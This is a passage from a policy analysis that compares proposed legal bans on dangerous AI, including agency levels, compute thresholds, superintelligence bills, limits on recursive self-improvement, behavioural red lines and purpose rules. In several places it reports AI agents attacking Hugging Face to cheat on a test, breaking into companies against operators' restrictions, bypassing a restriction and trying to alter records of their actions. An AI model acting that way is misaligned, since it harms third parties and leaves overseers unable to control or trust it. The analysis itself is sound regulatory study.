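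### Programs that write programs

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, choose a boundary that an inspector might find in the source code. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked. They sort systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
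|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to run a function, and with what inputs | Which functions it can run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

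Mitchell and colleagues think only the last of the five levels, where a system writes and runs its own code, should be off limits. At the other four, developers control the code that the model can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for instance. A system at the last level can create security holes that nobody foresaw, and it may find a way round the limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and marketing material and considered how giving up control affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that benefits such as efficiency can also grow with autonomy, but saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their position is a reasoned judgement, and they did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm.

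They support it with a nuclear example. In 1980 American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep a person between a computer and a missile. But a machine that launched missiles whenever an alarm sounded would only choose between two fixed paths, which would make it a router. The danger comes from what the machine controls, so a ban on the top level of agency would not prevent it.

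However, the ban would cover most of the agents people find useful. The ten-line loop belongs at the top level because it runs any command the model writes. Ordinary programming agents belong there too, and software work dominated Stein's survey of agent functions. Mitchell and colleagues also describe the forbidden systems as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, an agent that writes programs in a sealed workspace might be legal, but its legality would depend on how well someone had sealed the workspace.

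Developers could also evade the line with an agent that appears to fall below it. Suppose an agent's only approved function operates a web browser. The agent can open a website that runs programs, type one in and run it. It looks like a multi-step agent because its developer wrote every function it uses, yet it can run any code.

### Narrow skills and limited access

Bengio and colleagues, whose own design removes goals, also suggest more direct limits on what agents know and can do. A developer can train a narrow agent on limited data for one job, or extract a specialist from a general model. Developers can also restrict the actions available to an agent to those in its field, so that it can only steer a car or only operate a drug-discovery robot.

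Narrowness is most reliable when it comes from training. No instruction will make the software that steers a car hack computers, because its training never covered how computers work. Its owner would need a different model for that. But a general model told to handle only invoices still has all its other knowledge, and a new instruction can put that knowledge to use.

Developers will often broaden even systems trained to be narrow, because breadth can make them better at their task. Aguirre points out that a car needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to drive as reliably as people require, though driving seems like a narrow task. Developers can also connect several narrow systems into one that may be both general and capable. Aguirre recommends such combinations, provided that people can follow and control what passes between the parts. A regulator who approved each part separately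 could miss what they do together, whether people connected them on purpose or the agents colluded.

Limits on access have the opposite problem, because they are easy to add and just as easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues observe that allowing internet access concedes much more than it sounds, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. No regulator can rely on such limits once people have downloaded a model, and downloadable models are no longer harmless. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users.

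The table shows how each rule scores on the four tests that separate the bomb from chlorine. Coverage here mainly means coverage of loss of control, because most of these rules do little about people misusing tools.

| Rule | Boundary | Coverage | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple intersection | Disputed terms, but testable before release | Good | Low for most agents, high for the best ones | Moderate, since the line is drawn at the model |
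| Computing caps | Clear | Good until efficiency erodes them | Low at first, rising as the caps fall | Long at first, shrinking each year |
| No self-written code | Clear on paper, leaky in practice | Misses simple systems that control dangerous things | High, because it bans programming agents | A few lines of software |
| Limited access | Clear on a cloud company's machines, poor elsewhere | Good while the limits hold | High for agents that need wide access | A change of settings |
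| Narrow skills only | Clear if the narrowness comes from training | Good, apart from collusion | High, because it bans general assistants | Long only if general models are also restricted |

The rules that score best on distance all apply to the model or the computers that train it. Rules about the surrounding software leave almost no gap between legal and illegal systems. Limiting models to narrow skills also no longer provides a long distance if the law lets people keep general models as chatbots, because someone who wants a general agent can start from a chatbot instead of improving a specialist model.

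### Three vague terms

If a rule prohibits only systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent, an inspector can clear a system as soon as it plainly fails one of those conditions. A self-driving car is obviously not general, so nobody has to decide whether it is intelligent. This helps answer lawyers who might object that all three terms are vague, and that combining them makes the rule much vaguer than one about agency alone. Each extra term does, however, give a company something more to argue about.

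Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems. For each of the three properties, 700 systems clearly lack it, 200 are doubtful and 100 clearly have it, and the properties occur independently. A ban on autonomy alone would catch 100 systems and leave 200 in dispute. If the ban applied only to systems with all three properties, 27 systems (0.3^3 of the total) would not clearly fail any condition. One of these would clearly meet all three, and 26 would be in dispute, down from 200. The other 99 systems that the autonomy ban would have caught would be either legal or in dispute.

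Reducing the number of systems a regulator must examine matters more as agents multiply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. A rule against agency alone would make all of them suspect, whereas a rule against the combination would let a regulator ignore those running on models too weak to qualify.

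The objection still has some force in the hardest cases. Of the 27 systems left in the example, 26 are disputed, and they would belong to the companies with the best lawyers. Aguirre says the properties also tend to rise together, so real systems will cluster near the line more than these invented ones do. Prohibiting only systems that meet every condition is therefore a good way to spare harmless agents, and it gives the regulator more time for the hardest cases, but it does not make those cases any easier.

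### Whether the line is already behind us

By the tests in Aguirre's table, the leading agents of late 2026 appear to have all three properties. He counted GPT-4 as strong in generality and o3 as strong in intelligence, and newer models are well ahead of both. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a broad index of AI capabilities in November. On autonomy, agents have spent days on cryptography research and broken into real companies without anyone directing each step. They did some of this despite their operators' restrictions, which makes it hard to argue that they need close supervision.

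The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included their successors. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

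Agents have also done poorly at independent AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human researchers' technique did, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result covers only one technique, but it suggests that agents could not yet take over the work of improving AI.

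Clarifying the threshold resolves much of the disagreement. Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for a system that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as top experts, without help. Agents that fail an employer's standard do not meet that definition. But his strictest licensing applies at a lower threshold, to systems that are strong in all three properties. Today's best agents very probably meet it, although a company could still dispute whether they match experts across a broad enough range. Agents that fall short as employees can also still be a security threat, since those that attacked Hugging Face did not need skills such as graphic design.

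A rule against building such systems would therefore come after some of them were on sale. Aguirre warned that a capability is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread. The NPT's negotiators had a similar problem and solved it with a cut-off date, which left five countries with their bombs. Governments could likewise accept existing models and forbid stronger ones, but this would reward the companies that had moved fastest and leave in use the models that caused the incidents of 2026.

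They could instead apply the licensing rules to models already in service. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but not copies people have downloaded. If the rules required a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, the leading developers would probably have to suspend their best products, because nobody yet knows how to prove such a limit for a capable, general agent. In early 2025 that requirement would mostly have denied society things it did not yet have, but by December 2026 it would take away agents that businesses use every day.

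## Prohibitions defined by capability, activity or conduct

A law can forbid dangerous AI without mentioning agents. Some bills that American politicians announced in 2026 would forbid AI that is too capable, and others would forbid AI that builds its own successors. Campaigners have asked governments to outlaw particular behaviour, such as resisting a shutdown. Governments could also copy the chemical weapons treaty and forbid AI systems according to what their owners intend to do with them. Unlike a ban on agents, all these rules would allow a simple bidding bot, and several would cover systems that never act.

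### Bans on superintelligence

In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined other technology leaders in a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) repeats this wording. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, a definition that does not require the AI to act. Bengio's Scientist AI could meet it by becoming good enough at answering questions, and its builders would then need the same scientific agreement and public support as anyone else.

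Sanders and Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, offered a legal definition of superintelligence in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of fields or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government. Developing or deploying such a system would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They therefore treat superintelligence, rather than agency, as the counterpart of the bomb.

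The choice between "match" and "exceed" determines whether the ban applies to a machine nobody has built or to products already on sale. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human ability. Matching people is much easier, especially if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, who can't translate Finnish, repair a payroll program or summarise case law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill would have outlawed Astra. But none of the leading models that Epoch AI tested in late 2026 met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so OpenAI's lawyers could contradict Brockman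 and argue that Astra does not match humans.

An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, makes agency part of the definition of superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it that September. It uses nearly the same words about matching human performance as the Sanders and Casar definition, but adds two conditions. The AI must be able to operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in pursuit of broad objectives, and it must potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. A machine that only answered questions would not count as superintelligent under this bill, however much it knew, though it would under the Sanders and Casar definition. Rather than ban superintelligence, the bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in testing run by the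 Department of Energy, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

A ban on only AI that is better than people at nearly everything would take away nothing people have today, though they would give up whatever such a system might have done for them. It would protect well against loss of control, and it would also forbid the superhuman adviser that a tool-only rule permits. But it would miss narrower dangers. The models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026 were very probably not better than people at nearly everything, so the ban would have allowed them.

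Timing is a bigger difficulty. A company learns what a model can do by testing it after training, by which time a forbidden model would already exist. Sanders and Casar anticipate this, since they would give a new federal agency the job of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". A state has to assemble a bomb on purpose, but a laboratory could build a forbidden model by accident, in a training run that everyone expected to be legal. Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI development until the agency has rules, which would make such an accident less likely but would forbid far more than superintelligence.

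### Counting calculations instead

A regulator can count calculations while a model is being trained, without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, has based a draft treaty on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. Scher had conceded a few months earlier, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to verify whether a given AI is benign or dangerous. The treaty's computation thresholds avoid this problem by applying to agents and tools alike, although a treaty body could approve exceptions for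 specialised models, such as medical ones.

The table sets the thresholds in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) beside those of other proposals.

| Calculations in training (FLOP) | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: the developer must report the run, and inspectors monitor it |
| 10^23 | MIRI: further training of an existing model becomes illegal |
| 10^24 | MIRI: all training becomes illegal |
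| about 2 × 10^25 | The amount that GPT-4 took |
| 10^26 | Hawley and Blumenthal: the developer must join the testing programme |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: all training becomes illegal |

MIRI would bar new general models trained with more than about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, which is about a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

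The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have one. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the hardware limit could train modest models in secret but would struggle to break the main ban. None of the other definitions leaves such a large gap in time and money between legal and illegal systems.

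MIRI modelled the first article of its draft treaty on the NPT. The NPT allows countries to enrich uranium under inspection, but MIRI would forbid the comparable step in AI, large training runs, because nobody knows in advance which one will produce a superintelligence. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every monitored run, and either country could request a short-notice inspection, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

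Like Aguirre's caps, these thresholds would weaken as algorithms improve, so MIRI adds a ban on research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It cites the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was classified from the moment anyone thought of it. Inspectors can't detect research the way they can find a warehouse of chips, so enforcing this part of the treaty would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The ban would also restrict scientists' freedom to publish far more than any limit on hardware does.

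Compute thresholds also miss models that have already been trained. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 ran on such models, so a treaty about future training would not have stopped them. The thresholds miss small specialised models too. Training AlphaFold took a fiftieth of the computation at which MIRI's monitoring starts, so a biological design model of that size could go unmonitored.

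### AI that builds better AI

MIRI would restrict AI research whether people or machines do it, while other proposals focus on research done by machines. Their concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this worry to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion".

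Calls to limit recursive self-improvement multiplied in September 2026. On the 24th, during the UN General Assembly, about 20 organisations urged governments to restrict it "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) lists among its individual signatories Stephen Omohundro, who first described the drives that AI systems with most goals would share. The signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify, though they do not propose a figure. The same day Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", while still arguing for controllable tools. His triple intersection describes a system, but this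 demand concerns what a company uses its systems for.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans to put such a limit into law. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that the bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory.

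All these proposals need to distinguish self-improvement from the way companies already develop AI. By May, according to Salvaggio, Claude had written 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its software. A law against any use of AI to build AI would close the leading laboratories. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement. Her employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, finds broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

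The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, treats the automation of AI research as a matter of degree, with recursive self-improvement as the extreme at which the process no longer needs people. No one has reached that extreme, because people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Similarly, an OpenAI employee told Axios that AI systems do most of the work of training the company's experimental models, but people direct the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

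Banning only the extreme case would disrupt very little today, but a company could easily evade the ban by keeping one employee to approve the machines' plans each morning. A company could also argue that Claude is not improving itself when it helps to train the next Claude, because it is helping to make another model, not rewriting its own weights. If lawmakers close that gap by covering any AI that helps to build a better one, they will also cover a start-up that uses a coding agent to improve its spam filter.

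### How a limit could work when AI writes the code

Rules could instead tighten as AI takes over more of the research. An essay published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Starts to Build Itself", 2026), proposes five levels.

| What AI does in research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gives routine help, such as writing code | No extra restrictions |
| Optimises something automatically towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
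| Proposes hypotheses and changes the design of models | Limit its resources and permissions, and have outsiders test it |
| Does most of the research | Require a special licence and continuous audits |
| Runs the whole cycle of improvement | Forbid it without supervision, and assess any experiment internationally |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, would be at the second level. It has a language model suggest algorithms, tests them automatically and keeps the better ones. Google has used it to improve chip design and AI training. According to the essay, every publicly known case falls well short of the full cycle. It also recommends splitting the cycle so that no system both proposes a change and decides whether it is an improvement. Auditors could check this more easily than how "recursive" a laboratory has become, since they would only need to see which permissions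 each system has. If both systems were copies of the same model, they could still share blind spots or cooperate.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how close a laboratory is to the top level. Research can go no faster than the work that still has to wait for people. Let h be the part of the work that only people can do, measured by the time it used to take, and suppose that AI does the rest s times as fast as people did. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

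1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast as they would, research goes about 9 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make it 10 times as fast. If AI does all the work, research goes 100 times as fast, and a better AI could make it 1,000 times as fast. This calculation ignores other delays, such as waiting for experiments to run, but it suggests that a limit could work by protecting the part people do. A law might require people to choose the experiments and allow them enough time to understand the results. It would be difficult to prevent people from simply approving the AI's choices with a keystroke.

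On 7 December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with a more measurable limit. It would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and outsiders would verify monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced the same day would also impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

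Measuring a share of computing power requires someone to classify what each chip is doing. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for experiments that AI agents design, which just meets a cap of 10 per cent. If an employee then starts approving each design with a click, the laboratory can claim that people direct those experiments and that its share is zero, even though the chips are doing the same work as before.

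Outsiders have also struggled to see how far the automation has gone. Anthropic commissioned the testing organisation METR to estimate it, and METR concluded that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version, supposedly because it might help competitors. To address this, AI Safety Connect proposes auditors who choose their own tests and may publish what they find. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asks governments to invest in hardware that can verify how China and the United States use their chips under a future agreement.

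How well a limit on self-improvement meets the distance test depends on who wants to break it. An outsider would need a capable model, skilled engineers and many chips. A leading laboratory already has all of these and would only have to stop asking its employees for permission. The limit would also delay superintelligence without removing any existing danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, not to build a better AI, and people could still develop a superintelligence slowly by hand. A broad limit would also weaken some protection, because safety researchers use the same methods. According to the Huxiu essay, Claude has carried out about 800 hours of AI safety experiments.

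### Red lines for behaviour

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that must never happen. Three months before that deadline, AI Safety Connect and its fellow signatories were still urging governments to open negotiations on thresholds. A red line can apply to a use of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or to something a system does by itself, such as copying itself onto other people's computers.

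American bills contain some tentative wording for the second kind. Hawley and Blumenthal list seven forms of "loss-of-control scenario" for their programme to study. One is a system that "deviates from rules" set by its designers or operators. That would include a chatbot that writes 600 words when its operator allows 500, so the phrase is too broad to work as a prohibition. Another is a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which is much closer to what people fear. A similar clause in Khanna's bill would ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

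Lawmakers need to forbid the behaviour, not the ability. As first announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Sanders and Casar bill would have banned systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". But preventing a program from closing is an ordinary programming task that any good coding agent can do. In the later summary, the ban no longer mentions these abilities, and the new agency would supervise their removal instead. Removing them may be impossible without making a coding agent worse at its job.

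A ban on behaviour resembles the nuclear test-ban treaty, which forbids explosions rather than weapons. When OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board that the company had deleted, they bypassed a restriction, and an investigator could establish this without deciding whether the agents had goals. Such a ban would sacrifice almost nothing useful, because hardly anyone wants to buy a system that resists being switched off.

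Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. A single illegal test also seldom kills anyone, while the first AI system to escape its owners' control permanently might be a catastrophe. Punishment afterwards would then be pointless, and a court cannot deter a model in any case. The law therefore has to require developers to prevent the behaviour, which means showing before release that it will not happen. Tests cannot yet show that, particularly for models that detect signs of being tested. A model can also go from good behaviour to bad without a slow step in between, since the same weights can follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

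Bans on what systems do by themselves would also miss most misuse. For example, they would not cover a model that helps a poisoner and stops when he tells it to, because the model has not subverted anything.

### Forbidden purposes

A general purpose criterion for AI, modelled on the rule for chemicals, would apply most naturally to obedient systems. It might forbid anyone to develop, keep or use an AI system to kill large numbers of people, attack vital services or persecute political opponents, and require the abilities and scale of any system to be consistent with a permitted purpose. Other proposals already contain parts of this rule. Khanna's bill would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. MIRI imagines that the first step towards its treaty could be a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as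 attacking critical infrastructure.

The clause about scale would let inspectors compare a system's capacity with its stated purpose, as they can compare a quantity of chlorine with its stated use. Suppose an interior ministry says its speech-recognition system is for subtitling three hours of press conferences a day. Inspectors find that it can transcribe 167,000 hours a day, enough for every telephone call in a large city. That is more than 50,000 times what the stated purpose needs, so the inspectors can reject the explanation even if the ministry admits nothing.

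This works only for systems that serve one purpose. A cloud company with a million customers can justify almost any amount of computing, and a biologist can justify a model that designs viruses because she designs them for vaccine research. The rule then depends on the owner's intentions, which can change overnight. The ministry could also change its justification and describe the eavesdropping as law enforcement, a purpose the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. Whether the rule restrained a police state would depend on how narrowly its drafters defined that exception and whether the state let inspectors in.

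A purpose rule requires almost nothing of honest users beyond inspections, and it can cover a murderer's use of a narrow tool. It does not cover accidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had legal purposes for the agents that broke into real systems. A company that lost control of a superintelligence while trying to cure cancer would also have complied with the rule.

### Five definitions and seven systems

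The table applies five of the definitions to the same systems. For simplicity, it treats Aguirre's triple intersection (high autonomy, generality and intelligence together) as forbidden, although he would license some such systems. "Superintelligence" means AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, and "self-improvement" means AI research that no person directs. The purpose rule is the one sketched above.

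| System | Any agent | Triple intersection | Superintelligence | Self-improvement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding bot | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Biological design model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the user |
| Superhuman question-answerer | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the user |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the user |
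| Agents doing AI research | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if nobody directs them | Allowed |
| State surveillance system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if the state obeys |
| General agent that outperforms all humans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed until it works on a successor | Allowed for a legal purpose |

The ban on agents forbids the bidding bot, which is the clearest unnecessary sacrifice, and still permits three systems that people could use to do great harm. Two of them, the biological model and the surveillance system, are narrow, so a ban on superintelligence or on the triple intersection permits them too. Only the purpose rule covers them, and it can do so while letting vaccine researchers and people who want subtitles use the same software. In the biologist's case, however, a rule that "depends on the user" is very hard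 to enforce, because once a design model is free to download, the authorities may learn its user's purpose only when people fall ill.

Whether a rule forbids the superhuman question-answerer can depend on a few words. A tool-only rule allows it because it never acts. The triple intersection probably covers it, but only because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. The limit on self-improvement allows it even though an engineer could ask it how to build its successor and follow the instructions, because the engineer would nominally be directing the research.

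The purpose rule's worst omission is in the last row. It would allow a company to build an agent more capable than all of humanity as long as the company meant well. The limit on self-improvement would also allow it, provided that people had directed its development. Both omissions are serious because this system is the most likely to escape control, though neither rule was designed to stop it. The bans on agents, the triple intersection and superintelligence would all forbid it, so a government that cared only about this row could choose whichever of the three ruled out the fewest harmless systems. That would be the ban on superintelligence, if regulators could recognise a superintelligence in time. If they could not, they would have to count calculations instead, which would also rule out many harmless models.

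A government could also combine rules. Banning superintelligence, limiting undirected AI research and forbidding certain purposes would together cover every dangerous system in the table, at least in part, and still allow the bidding bot. None of the three rules mentions agency. But combining them would not fix their flaws. An inspector would still have to judge intentions for the first half of the table, and a laboratory could still finish training a system before discovering that it was a superintelligence.

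The coding agent is the hardest case. The ban on agents, and probably the triple intersection, would forbid it to everyone, including programmers who use it to repair dangerous software. The other rules would let a well-meaning company run it with any access the company chose, which is how agents under test came to attack strangers' computers. If "superintelligence" had Sanders and Casar's looser meaning, the coding agent might be illegal, but so might the chatbot that attacked nobody and uses the same model.
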